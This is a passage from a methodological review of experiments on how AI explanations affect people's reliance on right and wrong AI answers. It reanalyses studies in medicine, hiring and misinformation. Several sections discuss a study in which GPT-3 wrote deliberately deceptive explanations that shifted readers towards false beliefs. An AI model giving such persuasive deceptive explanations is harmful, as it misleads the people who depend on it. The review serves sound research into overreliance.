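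One false headline said that Planned Parenthood, an American reproductive health organisation, was planning an event called "Abort-a-Palooza". The deceptive label marked this as true. The deceptive explanation added that the organisation was launching a nationwide bus tour with stops in several cities.

Deceptive explanations shifted people's beliefs towards the wrong answer more than deceptive labels alone did. Both conditions gave the same kind of wrong answer, so the difference is good evidence that the explanations increased overreliance. The study measured overreliance as a change in belief rather than a decision to accept or reject the answer. A comparison with people who saw no AI could not have shown this, because the difference would have included the effect of the wrong label.

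The paper's title refers to a different result, that deceptive explanations changed beliefs more often than honest ones. This is harder to interpret because people who start out mostly right have more room to move when the AI is wrong. For example, someone who rates a true headline 4 can move only one point up after an honest explanation but three points down after a deceptive one. The label-only arm can help here too. If deceptive labels change beliefs more often than honest labels by a similar amount, the explanations aren't responsible for the gap.

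The deceptive explanations were also unusually good. GPT-3, an early language model, wrote five honest and five deceptive explanations for each of 40 headlines. To study deceptive explanations at their best, the researchers ranked these with an automatic filter, checked the top-ranked ones and kept 28 headlines with one explanation of each kind. The result therefore applies better to deliberate deception than to the explanations an AI gives when it makes ordinary mistakes.

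An earlier version, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), also included trivia. In one sample item, the researchers marked the statement that an aeroplane's black box is black as true, and the explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive. Flight recorders are orange, so people persuaded by that explanation would have been counted as deceived even though it was correct. The 2025 paper reports results only for the headlines, so this item doesn't affect them.

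Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, ran a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students. Misleading AI explanations made the students' diagnoses significantly less accurate than those of a control group without explanations. Correct explanations did not significantly improve accuracy. After misleading explanations, the students' confidence was not reliably higher for right diagnoses than for wrong ones.

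What the drop in accuracy shows about explanations depends on what the control group saw. If the control group saw the AI's wrong diagnosis without the explanation, the drop shows how much harm the misleading explanation added. If it saw only the case, the wrong diagnosis itself could have caused some or all of the drop. The trial would then show that wrong advice with an explanation is harmful, but not that the explanation made it more harmful.

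Teng and colleagues conclude that misleading explanations do more harm than correct ones do good. Their evidence is a significant loss and a non-significant gain, which is weaker support than it seems because a moderate gain could easily fail to reach significance with only 111 students. A better test would compare the sizes of the loss and the gain directly. Even if the loss is larger, students could still do better overall if the AI is right often enough, and break-even accuracy measures how often that is.

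### A confidence score

A confidence score is easier to produce than an explanation and quicker to read, so a designer may want to know whether the explanation is worth adding. Bansal and colleagues showed the AI's confidence in all their AI arms, so they measured what an explanation adds to the score. Cohen and colleagues put the score and the explanation in separate arms to test which works better.

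Their second puzzle experiment had 100 people in five groups. People without AI were right 24.6% of the time. The four groups with AI were right between 53.5% and 60.5% of the time, and these accuracies did not differ significantly. But people who read a written explanation recovered from the AI's mistakes only 16.2% of the time, against 37.5% for those who saw the AI's estimated probability of being right. The explanation readers also followed the AI's correct answers more often, 84.2% of the time against 75.8%.

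The gap in recovery is large, but each arm had only 20 people, and the difference across the four AI arms fell just short of significance (p = 0.055). The researchers also became more cautious. In August 2026 they replaced their first title, which referred to a "Persuasion Paradox", and concluded that no single kind of support works everywhere. The comparison also can't show whether the explanation made people worse at catching mistakes or the number made them better, so the answer-only arm is needed too.

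In a third experiment, 80 people answered ten law school admission questions with an AI that was right 60% of the time. This time the explanation was far better than the number:

| What people saw with the AI's answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing (answer-only arm) | 48.5% |
| The AI's stated probability of being right | 47.0% |
| An explanation by a human expert | 55.5% |
| An explanation by a language model | 72.5% |

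People who read the language model's explanation also recovered from the AI's mistakes most often, 47.5% of the time compared with 35.0% for people shown the probability. This is one of the clearest cases of an explanation helping, because the answer-only arm rules out the answer as the cause of the 24-point gain. The group that read the explanation was also more accurate than the AI, which scored 60%. But the experiment had no arm without AI, so it can't show whether they did better than they would have alone.

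### An explanation without content

When an explanation makes people accept more answers, the cause may be its content or simply the presence of a reason. A *placebo explanation* looks like a reason but gives the judge no information about whether the answer is right. An example would be "This meal is recommended because our analysis found it suitable."

The idea of a placebo explanation comes from social psychology, where experimenters found that people were more likely to grant a request that came with a justification, even an empty one. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to AI advice. Thirty people used a prototype nutrition recommender with no explanation, a placebo explanation or a real one. Placebo and real explanations produced similar levels of trust. The study's main contribution was its design,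 because the sample was small and trust is not the same as accepting wrong answers.

Other experiments give mixed support to the idea that giving any reason is enough to persuade people. Lai and Tan's heatmap of random words was in effect a placebo, and it raised acceptance almost as much as the real heatmap. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) discusses an experiment in which explanations increased the AI's influence on people, but good explanations increased it no more than poor ones.

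Danry and colleagues found that content did matter. Deceptive explanations changed beliefs less when they were logically invalid, meaning that the stated reason didn't support the verdict. MIT Media Lab's *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) describes the invalid explanations as unrelated to the headline, which makes them close to placebos. But each headline had only one deceptive explanation, either valid or invalid, so the comparison is between different headlines, and some may be easier to believe than others.

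A better test would show people the same answer with a real explanation in one arm, with a placebo explanation in another, and alone in a third. The difference between the placebo and answer-only arms is the effect of having a reason at all, and the difference between the real and placebo arms is the effect of the explanation's content. Both differences need to be measured separately for right and wrong answers. If the placebo raises acceptance of wrong answers as much as the real explanation does, the explanation's particular arguments aren't what misleads people.

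The placebo should match the real explanation in length and style. Danry and colleagues checked that their honest and deceptive explanations didn't differ in word count, sentiment, reading level or subjectivity, and the same checks would work for a placebo. The placebo must also be believable. If judges notice that it gives no real reason for the answer, they may trust the AI less than if it had given no explanation, and the real explanation will then look better than it is. An explanation borrowed from another question has this problem, because most judges will see that it doesn't fit.

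### When the explanation makes no difference

Nagendran and colleagues asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe fluid and a drug that raises blood pressure for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Every doctor had different patients in each of four arms: no advice, the doses that other doctors had prescribed, an AI's suggested doses, and the AI's suggestion with an explanation showing which patient data had most influenced it.

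The AI's suggestion alone shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 ml per hour from what doctors prescribed without advice, compared with 85 ml per hour when the suggestion came with an explanation. For the other drug, the shift was the same with and without the explanation. Doctors spent about as long on each case with the explanation (83 seconds) as without it (79 seconds), and their ratings of the explanation's usefulness were unrelated to how closely they followed the AI.

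This null result concerns only the explanation's influence on doctors. These patients have no agreed correct dose, so the study can't show whether an explanation made doctors follow bad suggestions more often. Nagendran and colleagues also propose that the suggestion alone may already have moved most doctors as far as they were willing to go. Some doctors commented that the data the AI had relied on made no physiological sense. The finding therefore applies to one simple kind of explanation, which many experts found unconvincing.

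The résumé experiments provide a stronger null result, because Cecil and colleagues knew which advice was wrong. In the groups given advice, 517 people each saw four pieces of wrong advice and rejected them about 62% of the time. Adding an explanation did not significantly change this rate in any of the three experiments. With an explanation, the estimated rejection rate was higher in the first, lower in the second and almost unchanged in the third.

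When the three estimates are pooled, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 points less rejection of wrong advice to about 6 points more. So these explanations probably didn't increase overreliance by much, if at all. They also did little to prevent it, though that was their purpose. The bar charts made people more confident when the advice was wrong.

Other explanations have reduced overreliance compared with showing the answer alone. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two studies in which people saw an AI's suggested solution with no explanation, a partial one or a full one. In one study, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar mistakes. They were less likely to accept wrong suggestions with partial explanations than with none, and less likely still with full explanations. Studies that used the answer alone as the comparison have therefore found that explanations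 increase overreliance, reduce it or leave it unchanged, so the choice of comparison can't be the only reason their results differ.

### How many arms to include

Each extra arm leaves fewer judges in the others. Splitting 400 judges evenly puts 200 in each of two arms but only 80 in each of five, so the standard error of a comparison between two arms is about 58% larger in the five-arm study. A study that has enough judges for only two arms should use the answer-only arm and the explanation arm.

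A study of several explanation formats should put more judges in the answer-only arm than in any other, because every format's effect is measured against it. If the aim is to compare each format with the answer alone, the estimates are most precise when the number of judges in the answer-only arm equals the number in each other arm times the square root of the number of formats. With four formats, that is twice as many.

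## Holding the AI's answer fixed while the explanation changes

A study that compares two kinds of explanation should change only the explanation. This is easy to get wrong when a language model writes both the answer and the explanation, because asking for a different explanation can change the answer too.

Language models produce text a small piece at a time, and each piece depends on the text before it, including the instructions. If the model reasons before answering, the answer depends on the reasoning. The process usually involves some randomness too, so a model can give different answers to the same prompt.

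Judges in one arm may therefore see more right answers than judges in another. Let q be how often judges get a question right when the AI is wrong. If one format makes the AI right on an extra share e of the questions, the judges' accuracy rises by

e × (R − q)

even if the explanation itself does nothing. On yes-or-no questions, q is simply 1 − W. In the explanation arm of the invented example at the start, where R was 85% and W was 65%, an AI that was five points more accurate would make the judges 2.5 points more accurate.

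Reporting separate acceptance rates for right and wrong answers doesn't fully solve this. Suppose a model gets five questions wrong, and judges accept the most obvious error 20% of the time and each of the others 50% of the time. The acceptance rate for wrong answers is 44%. If a different prompt corrects the obvious error, the rate rises to 50%, although the judges are no more gullible than before.

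Two medical studies published in 2026 show how much it matters whether the AI's answer is held fixed. One fixed the AI's diagnoses and found that written explanations made lay people accept more of them, right or wrong. The other let the diagnoses vary and found that step-by-step explanations helped radiologists.

### Skin images with fixed diagnoses

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier that made every diagnosis. For the written explanations, they gave GPT-4V, a language model that can read images, the picture and the classifier's diagnosis, and asked it to explain that diagnosis to a lay person, whether the diagnosis was right or wrong.

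The judges, 623 people without medical training, decided whether photographs of skin showed melanoma (a dangerous cancer) or a nevus (an ordinary mole). Each judge saw 12 images from a pool of 82. The 12 were chosen so that the AI was right on ten and wrong on two, close to its real accuracy. Judges decided on each image both with and without the AI, and half saw the AI's diagnosis before giving any answer of their own.

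The table shows how much the AI changed judges' accuracy, in percentage points, in each of the four arms. Without the AI, judges were right 69.7% of the time on average.

| What judges saw | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and the AI's confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Diagnosis and a heatmap of the areas that influenced it | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Diagnosis and similar images with the same diagnosis | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
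| Diagnosis and a written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written explanation was the most harmful when the AI was wrong. It looks best in the last column only because the AI was right on five images out of six. Since every arm drew on the same diagnoses, the quality of the AI's answers can't explain these differences.

Most of the loss came from the wrong diagnosis itself. Judges who saw the wrong diagnosis with only a confidence score lost 14.6 points, and the written explanation added 6.5 points to that loss. When the AI was right, the explanation added 4.8 points to the gain.

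With only two options, these figures translate directly into acceptance rates. Compared with the bare diagnosis, the written explanation raised acceptance of right diagnoses by 4.8 points and of wrong ones by 6.5 points. Neither rise is statistically significant by itself (p = 0.18 and p = 0.11), but the written explanation significantly widened the gap between accuracy when the AI was right and when it was wrong, by 11.3 points (interaction p = 0.03).

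The test shows that judges became more willing to accept answers in general, but it isn't evidence that the explanation affected right and wrong answers differently. Accepting more answers raises accuracy when the AI is right and lowers it when the AI is wrong, so the 11.3 points are the sum of the two rises in acceptance. Whether judges became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones depends on the difference between those rises, which is only 1.7 points and could easily be chance. Even the evidence for greater acceptance is moderate, since this was one of three explanation formats and the other two showed no significant interaction.

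The small number of wrong diagnoses is another limitation. If the classifier was about as accurate on the whole pool as on the images each judge saw, the pool contained only about 14 errors, so a few unusually persuasive explanations could strongly affect the results.

One of the wrong diagnoses shows how an explanation can persuade. The classifier mistook a dysplastic nevus, a harmless mole that looks irregular, for melanoma. The written explanation described the mole's symmetry, border and colour, including a mismatch between its two halves. Before starting, judges had read a tutorial on the ABCDE rule, a checklist for melanoma that begins with asymmetry, border and colour, and the researchers had told GPT-4V to follow the same rule. A judge who checked the explanation against the image would have found that the features were at least partly there, but the judge didn't know that harmless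 moles can have them too.

The prompt probably contributed, because it restricted GPT-4V to listing criteria it was certain of, which left no room for doubts about the diagnosis. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt may have encouraged a confident tone. The result is therefore best read as a finding about short, confident, one-sided explanations. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from his department, Columbia DBMI, the lead author similarly says that fluency can make an answer "feel more reasonable without making it more correct."

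The study also included 153 primary care physicians, who had the much harder task of naming the skin disease in a photograph without a list of options. Wrong AI diagnoses barely changed their accuracy. They gained less from the written explanation (17.7 points) than from the diagnosis alone (25.8 points), though this difference wasn't significant. Zewe reports in the MIT News article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians were more likely to recognize the AI's mistakes. But the physicians were right only 11.5% of the time without AI, so wrong advice could barely lower their accuracy. A physician who switched from one wrong diagnosis to the AI's wrong diagnosis would also show no change in accuracy.

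### Radiology cases with changing diagnoses

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, reached a much more favourable conclusion about explanations. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases from a diagnostic quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case had a short description of the patient and one or two scans, and the radiologists typed in a diagnosis. One group of 24 worked without AI. The other groups saw what GPT-4 had written in response to one of three prompts:

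- *Standard* (24 radiologists): the prompt asked only for a diagnosis. The outputs averaged 63 words, with little or no explanation.
- *Differential diagnosis* (30 radiologists): the prompt asked for a list of possible diagnoses with explanations. GPT-4 gave five, in order of likelihood.
- *Step-by-step* (23 radiologists): the prompt asked for a diagnosis with a step-by-step explanation. The outputs averaged 189 words.

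Radiologists given step-by-step explanations were the most accurate, by 12.2 points over those without AI, 7.2 points over those given the standard output, and 9.7 points over those given the differential diagnosis. The 95% confidence interval for the 7.2-point difference is 0.3 to 14.2 points.

The comparison with the standard output is the most informative about the explanation, but even the standard output contains slightly more than an answer. In the example in the paper, it has two sentences interpreting the scans before the diagnosis.

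The larger problem is that GPT-4 ran separately for each prompt and gave different diagnoses. It was right on 16 of the 20 cases (80%) with the step-by-step prompt and 15 (75%) with the standard one. A difference of one case could easily be luck, so it doesn't show that the step-by-step prompt is better at diagnosis. But the radiologists in the step-by-step arm still saw one more correct diagnosis.

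### How much the better diagnoses could explain

Spitzer and colleagues report how often radiologists followed right and wrong diagnoses, separately for correct and incorrect explanations. The rates below combine these figures, with the number of cases in each category worked out from the number of radiologists in each arm.

| | Standard | Step-by-step |
|---|---|---|
| Cases where the AI was right | 15 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
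| Radiologists followed right diagnoses | 88.9% | 92.4% |
| Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses | 28.3% | 30.4% |

Now suppose that radiologists with the standard output had seen right diagnoses in 80% of cases and had otherwise behaved just as they did. By the formula above, their accuracy would have risen by

0.05 × (88.9% − q).

The radiologists rejected 71.7% of the wrong diagnoses (1 − W). This is only an upper limit on q, because a radiologist who rejects a wrong diagnosis may type in another wrong one.

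Other results in the paper limit q more tightly. The standard group got 0.75 × 88.9% = 66.7 percentage points of its accuracy from following right diagnoses. The researchers also report that the AI alone was more accurate than every group of radiologists, so this group's accuracy was below 75%. The cases where the AI was wrong therefore added at most 8.3 points. Since these were a quarter of all cases, q was at most about 33%.

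The extra right diagnosis was therefore worth between

0.05 × (88.9% − 33%) = 2.8 points and 0.05 × 88.9% = 4.4 points.

That is roughly 40% to 60% of the 7.2-point advantage. Subtracting even the lower figure leaves 4.4 points, and a confidence interval as wide as the original would then include zero.

Most of the remainder comes from radiologists following correct diagnoses more often with step-by-step explanations (92.4%) than with the standard output (88.9%). Because the AI's diagnosis was correct in 80% of cases, this increase adds 2.8 points. Little if any of the remainder seems to come from catching errors, because radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step explanations (30.4%) as with the standard output (28.3%).

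Spitzer and colleagues argue that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians judge whether the AI is correct, so that they follow good advice and override bad advice. Their results support this when step-by-step reasoning is compared with the differential diagnosis. Radiologists given the differential diagnosis followed the AI's first-listed diagnosis between 63% and 80% of the time when it was wrong, depending on whether its explanation was correct. But the step-by-step explanations didn't reduce overreliance compared with the standard output. So the list of five diagnoses may simply have been a bad format, perhaps because, as the researchers suggest, it discouraged radiologists from considering anything not on it.

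### The researchers' own checks

Spitzer and colleagues describe the difference in the AI's accuracy as intentional, because in practice a hospital that chooses a prompt also gets whatever diagnoses that prompt produces. That is a fair defence if the question is which prompt to use, since a better diagnosis is a real benefit of the prompt, but not if the question is whether the explanation helps people check a diagnosis.

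To address that second question, the researchers ran two further analyses. One was a regression that adjusted for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were correct. After this adjustment, participants' odds of a correct diagnosis were still about 1.7 times as high with the step-by-step explanation as with the standard output (p = 0.016). This is the best evidence in the paper that the format had an effect beyond changing the AI's diagnoses.

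However, longer explanations have more room for mistakes, and by adjusting for those mistakes, the regression removes a disadvantage that longer formats would have in real use. A separate adjustment for decision time and for the length of the outputs and the radiologists' answers reduced the step-by-step format's advantage over the standard output to 2.5 points. That adjustment may understate the advantage, since step-by-step explanations are almost inevitably longer.

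The other analysis kept only cases where the AI's diagnosis and explanation were correct in every arm or incorrect in every arm. On these, radiologists were right 94.0% of the time with step-by-step explanations and 89.6% with the standard output, but the difference was not significant. The researchers point out that this analysis drops the cases where AI support made the most difference.

The analysis is also very small, with percentages that fit a set of only eight cases. The AI was probably right on all eight, because radiologists using it could hardly have reached 90% to 96% accuracy otherwise. If so, the analysis compares explanation formats only on correct diagnoses and does not test whether step-by-step explanations help people catch wrong ones.

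### Writing explanations for a given answer

The surest way to avoid the problem is to settle the answers before anyone writes an explanation. Xu and colleagues did this with a separate classifier. Palod and colleagues did it in their entrance-exam study by having the two-sided arguments written for answers the AI had already given.

Explanations for fixed answers can still help people. In the law school experiment described earlier, where a language model's explanation raised accuracy by 24 points, the AI was right on 60% of the questions in every arm. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* reports that the explanation raised agreement with the AI's right answers from 62.5% to 89.2%, and recovery from its wrong ones from 27.5% to 47.5%. The gain therefore divides into

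0.6 × 26.7 = 16 points from right answers and 0.4 × 20 = 8 points from wrong ones.

None of this gain can come from a more accurate AI. Although this study has only 20 people in each arm, it shows more clearly than the radiology study that explanations can help people recover from errors.

The drawback of this procedure is that the explanation isn't the reasoning that led to the answer. A model may have to defend an answer it would never have given on its own. Its argument might be so strained that judges notice the error, or more polished and one-sided than what it would have written while working out the problem. In either case, the measured rate at which judges accept wrong answers would be a poor guide to ordinary use.

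It also can't be used to study reasoning traces, since text written to fit an existing answer isn't the reasoning that led to it. For traces, the researcher can instead have the model produce a trace and an answer, then show both in one arm and only the answer in the other. This guarantees identical answers, but it works only when one format is a shortened version of another. It can't, for example, produce a trace and a differential diagnosis from the same output.

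Researchers can also run each prompt many times and keep an output that gives the wanted answer. The model then produced each explanation along with that answer. But if the model gives the answer in only one run out of 20, its reasoning in that run may be unusual, and judges may find it easier or harder to fault than the model's typical reasoning.

### Comparing only the items where the answers agree

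Researchers can instead let the model produce each format as it normally does and discard the items on which the answers differ. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that did this with 320 people. The tasks were to predict whether someone earned more than a certain amount and whether a student would pass a class. The language model GPT-4o made the predictions and explained them in response to three prompts, which asked for a neutral, a persuasive or an extremely persuasive explanation. A fourth group saw only the prediction.

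The three prompts gave the same prediction for 56 of 58 people in the income task and 55 of 58 students. The researchers chose 52 of the matching items for each task, on which the AI was about as accurate overall as on the full set. Explanations affected how often people followed the AI (p = 0.03), with the clearest increase for the neutral explanation. They did not significantly affect people's accuracy (p = 0.44). In an exploratory analysis, acceptance rose at least as much for wrong predictions as for right ones.

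The procedure was easy here because the prompts differed only in their last instruction and asked for the prediction before the explanation. The matched items still included plenty of errors, since GPT-4o was right on only about 67% to 76% of the full sets. Each person saw a random 20 of the 46 items in the main test, so the AI's accuracy varied from person to person, which added noise. Random assignment stops this from favouring one arm on average, but giving everyone the same number of wrong answers, as Xu and colleagues did, would have made the comparison more precise.

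When formats change the model's reasoning more deeply, a study can lose far more items. Spitzer and colleagues also required the explanations to match in correctness, and seem to have lost 12 of their 20 cases. Discarding items also skews the sample, because a model is most likely to change its answer on questions where it is unsure, and a good explanation may help most on those questions. The remaining errors are ones the model makes in every format, and people may find them harder or easier to catch than its other errors.

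A researcher who plans to discard items should therefore generate outputs for a much larger pool before recruiting anyone, and check how many wrong answers remain after the discards. The check has to compare answers item by item, because two prompts that are each right on 15 of 20 questions have the same accuracy but could disagree on as many as ten.

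## Asking for a judgement before and after the advice

By asking a judge for an answer both before and after the advice, researchers can tell whether a judge who accepted a wrong AI answer was persuaded by the advice or already believed that answer. The judge's final answer is the same in both cases, so it isn't enough to distinguish them.

Suppose judges already hold the AI's wrong answer in a share *a* of trials and switch to it in a share *s* of the rest. If judges who already agree never change their minds, the wrong acceptance rate is

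W = a + (1 − a) × s.

If judges give the same wrong answer as the AI in half of the trials before seeing its advice, and switch to the AI's answer in 20% of the others, W is 60%, and most of that is the judges' own error. If they give the same wrong answer in only 20% of the trials but switch in half of the others, W is again 60%, but most of it comes from judges giving up a different answer.

Prior agreement also reduces an explanation's effect on W. An explanation that raises *s* by 20 points raises W by 16 points when judges already agree with 20% of the wrong answers, but by only 10 points when they already agree with half.

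First judgements can also make comparisons between arms more precise if researchers include them as a covariate in a regression. This works better than subtracting each judge's first score from the final one, which gives a noisier measure than the final score alone if the two scores vary equally and their correlation is below 0.5. The correlation is likely to be that low when the advice moves people a lot.

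### Medical students before and after GPT-4o's advice

*When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used this design with 257 Chinese medical students. Each student answered 15 exam questions about which of five drugs to prescribe, for a total of 3,855 decisions. For each question, they divided 100 percentage points among the drugs according to how likely they thought each was to be right. They then predicted how much more certain the AI's advice would make them, read the advice, and divided the points again. The payment rule gave them a reason to state their true beliefs.

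The advice came from GPT-4o, which was right on 73.4% of the 817 questions in the test bank. The students averaged 61.7% on similar questions without AI. Some students saw one recommended drug, and others saw GPT-4o's top two with a probability for each. Half of each group also read an explanation.

Accuracy in this study means the probability that a student gave to the right drug after the advice.

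| | Without explanation | With explanation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 87.4% | 93.7% | +6.3 points |
| AI wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% | −4.9 points |

Because the AI was usually right, explanations raised overall accuracy by 3.3 points. The evidence for the harm is weaker than for the benefit. In a regression that accounts for repeated decisions by the same student, the estimated gain when the AI was right was 6.0 points (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 8.5), and the estimated loss when it was wrong was 4.4 points (0.3 to 8.6).

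An undated draft by Khanna, Wang and colleagues, *AI Transparency Paradox*, gives three different sets of figures. The abstract has a gain of 4.3 points and a loss of 4.6, the table has 6.3 and 4.9, and the text has regression estimates of 6.0 and 4.4. Both versions of the paper have the same table, so the table's figures are the ones to cite.

The draft also gives the students' accuracy before the advice, which shows how much the advice itself changed their beliefs:

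| Student's first choice | AI | Before advice | After advice alone | After advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 79.9% | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Wrong | Right | 8.4% | 74.6% | 88.4% |
| Right | Right | 85.6% | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 6.1% | 4.9% | 3.6% |

Explanations did the most harm when the student's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong. In these cases, the recommendation alone cut accuracy by 44 points, and adding an explanation cut it by another 14. A hospital that removed the explanations but kept the recommendations would therefore prevent only about a quarter of the loss.

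The students' first choice was right about 60% of the time when the AI was right but, judging from the averages, only about a third of the time when it was wrong. So the AI's mistakes were mostly on questions that the students also found hard, and fewer students started with a correct answer that an explanation could change. If their first choice had been right equally often in both cases, and they had changed their minds at the same rates, the explanations would have caused a loss of about 9 points instead of 4.9. The size of the loss therefore depends on which questions the AI got wrong as well as on how persuasive its explanations were.

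The last row of the table understates overreliance, because a student who switches from one wrong drug to the AI's wrong drug loses no accuracy. Across all cases of wrong advice, students moved an average of 47.8 percentage points towards or away from the AI's drug without an explanation and 55.5 with one. That 7.7-point increase is larger than the 4.9-point loss in accuracy.

### Explanations with probabilities

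Explanations of wrong advice lowered accuracy by 6.6 points when the advice gave probabilities and by 3.1 points when it named a single drug. Khanna and colleagues conclude that stating probabilities makes explanations more harmful, although others had expected probabilities to make people more cautious.

Their figures don't establish this. The 6.6-point loss is statistically significant and the 3.1-point loss is not, but the two losses differ by only 3.5 points, with a standard error of about 3.2. The researchers tested the difference directly on a related measure, the AI accuracy implied by the students' behaviour, and found it significant only at the 10% level.

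The students who saw probabilities also did better when the AI was wrong and gave no explanation. They gave the right drug a probability of 18.2%, compared with 10.4% for students who saw a single drug. With an explanation, their figure was 11.6%, slightly above that 10.4%. So seeing probabilities may have protected students from wrong advice, and the explanation may have removed much of that protection.

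One possible reason is that the advice with probabilities also named a second drug, which would sometimes have been the right one. In the paper's example, GPT-4o recommends atorvastatin with a probability of 70% and fenofibrate with 30%, and its explanation is that statins such as atorvastatin should come first. Explanations like this could have led students to reject the second drug when it was correct. To test the effect of the probabilities alone, a study would have to name the same drugs in both formats.

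### Are explanations of right and wrong answers equally persuasive?

Khanna and colleagues explain their results with a model of how students change their beliefs. It starts with an ideal student who knows how often the AI is right, μ, and assumes that a wrong AI is equally likely to name any of the other four drugs. If this student gave the AI's drug a probability p before the advice, the odds on that drug afterwards should be

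p ÷ (1 − p) × 4μ ÷ (1 − μ).

With μ at 0.73, the advice multiplies the student's odds that the AI's drug is right by almost 11. An explanation multiplies them again by e^(λq), where q is how persuasive the explanation is and λ is how easily the student is persuaded. For example, a student who gave the AI's drug a 5% chance should raise this to 36% after the bare advice. An explanation that doubles the odds would raise it to 53% and make that drug the student's first choice.

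The model assumes that q is the same on average for right and wrong answers. Explanations then move people towards the AI's answer equally in both cases, so their persuasiveness doesn't help people tell which answers to doubt. The researchers justify this assumption by arguing that a language model writes its explanation from what it has observed, without access to the truth.

That argument is incomplete. GPT-4o isn't told which of its answers are wrong, but it is given the question, and whatever causes a wrong answer may also cause a flaw in the explanation. For example, the explanation about Brazil's population described at the start contained figures that contradicted its own answer. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a study of people reading chest X-rays with AI help, found that explanations improved people's performance when the explanation and the AI's advice were both right or both wrong, and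 harmed it when only one was right. If an AI's wrong answers tend to come with visibly wrong explanations, the explanations could help people reject those answers.

Khanna and colleagues did not have anyone rate how persuasive the explanations were, but their data allow a partial test. For each decision, they calculated how accurate the AI would have to be to justify the student's change of mind, given what the student believed beforehand.

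| | Implied AI accuracy without explanation | With explanation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 83.9% | 88.2% | +4.3 points |
| AI wrong | 75.8% | 79.2% | +3.4 points |

The two increases are similar, as the model predicts, and their confidence intervals overlap heavily. But they are similar only when averaged over the two advice formats. When the advice named a single drug, explanations raised the implied accuracy by 4.3 points for right advice and lowered it by 1.4 for wrong advice. When the advice came with probabilities, explanations raised the implied accuracy by 4.2 points for right advice and 8.0 for wrong advice. These estimates are too imprecise to show that the premise fails in either format, but they don't give it much support.

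Khanna and colleagues write in their abstract that students treated explained AI as 15.2 points more accurate than it was. This may mislead readers, because the same table shows that the figure applies when the AI was right, and that 10.9 of those points were already present without an explanation.

The researchers also argue that explanations made students worse at telling right advice from wrong, but the implied accuracies show no such loss. Students treated right advice as more reliable than wrong advice by 8.1 points without explanations and by 9.0 points with them. The researchers compared how much students' beliefs changed, and found that explanations increased the change more for wrong advice than for right advice. But students already agreed with right advice more often, so they had less room to move towards it, and their beliefs changed more after wrong advice even without explanations.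 The implied accuracies allow for this difference.

A study can test the premise more directly by having a separate group rate how convincing each explanation is, without knowing which answers are right. If the explanations for wrong answers get lower ratings, they contain signs of error that people can detect, and the main experiment can show whether judges act on those signs.

### When the judge knows something the AI doesn't

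The medical students and GPT-4o had the same facts about each patient. In many jobs, people also have information that the AI lacks, and they need to use it to overrule the AI at the right moments. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) tested whether showing people an AI's reasoning interferes with their use of this information.

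Their 752 online participants played hiring managers and judged 40 invented candidates. For the first 20, they saw ratings for education and experience, the same ratings the AI had. For the other 20, they also saw a rating for personality fit, which counted most in the formula that determined who should be hired. The researchers told them that the AI didn't have this rating. For each candidate, participants made their own decision, saw the AI's recommendation and then decided again. They earned money for each correct decision.

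One group saw only the recommendation, one saw it with a single reason, and one saw it with three reasons.

| What people saw with the recommendation | Agreement without the private fact | Agreement with the private fact | Accuracy gain from the private fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| One reason | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Three reasons | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

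The private fact led people in all three groups to overrule the AI more often, but those who saw its reasoning did so less. The fact also raised their accuracy by 2.0 points less with one reason (p = 0.042) and 3.2 points less with three (p = 0.002) than it did for people who saw no reasoning. The length of the reasoning made almost no difference to agreement.

Chen and colleagues don't report agreement with right and wrong recommendations separately. But there were only two options, hire or don't hire, so we can work out part of the answer from their figures.

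Let c be the increase in correct overrides once people have the private fact, and m the increase in mistaken overrides, both as a share of all decisions. Agreement with the AI then falls by c + m. Accuracy rises by c − m, plus any change in the AI's own accuracy between the two sets of candidates. That change should be the same for every group.

Agreement fell by 2.5 points less in the group that saw three reasons than in the group that saw no reasoning, and accuracy rose by 3.2 points less. So c was smaller by (2.5 + 3.2) ÷ 2, or about 2.9 points, while m differed by less than half a point. The same calculation for the group that saw one reason gives a c that is 2.4 points smaller and an m that is almost the same.

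Showing the reasoning reduced correct overrides by between two and three per 100 decisions and barely reduced mistaken ones. This supports the researchers' conclusion that the reasoning crowded out people's own knowledge. But the calculation can't give the wrong acceptance rate, because it covers only the change between the two sets of candidates. People's first decisions could show how often they abandoned a correct view after reading the reasoning, but the paper reports only final agreement and accuracy.

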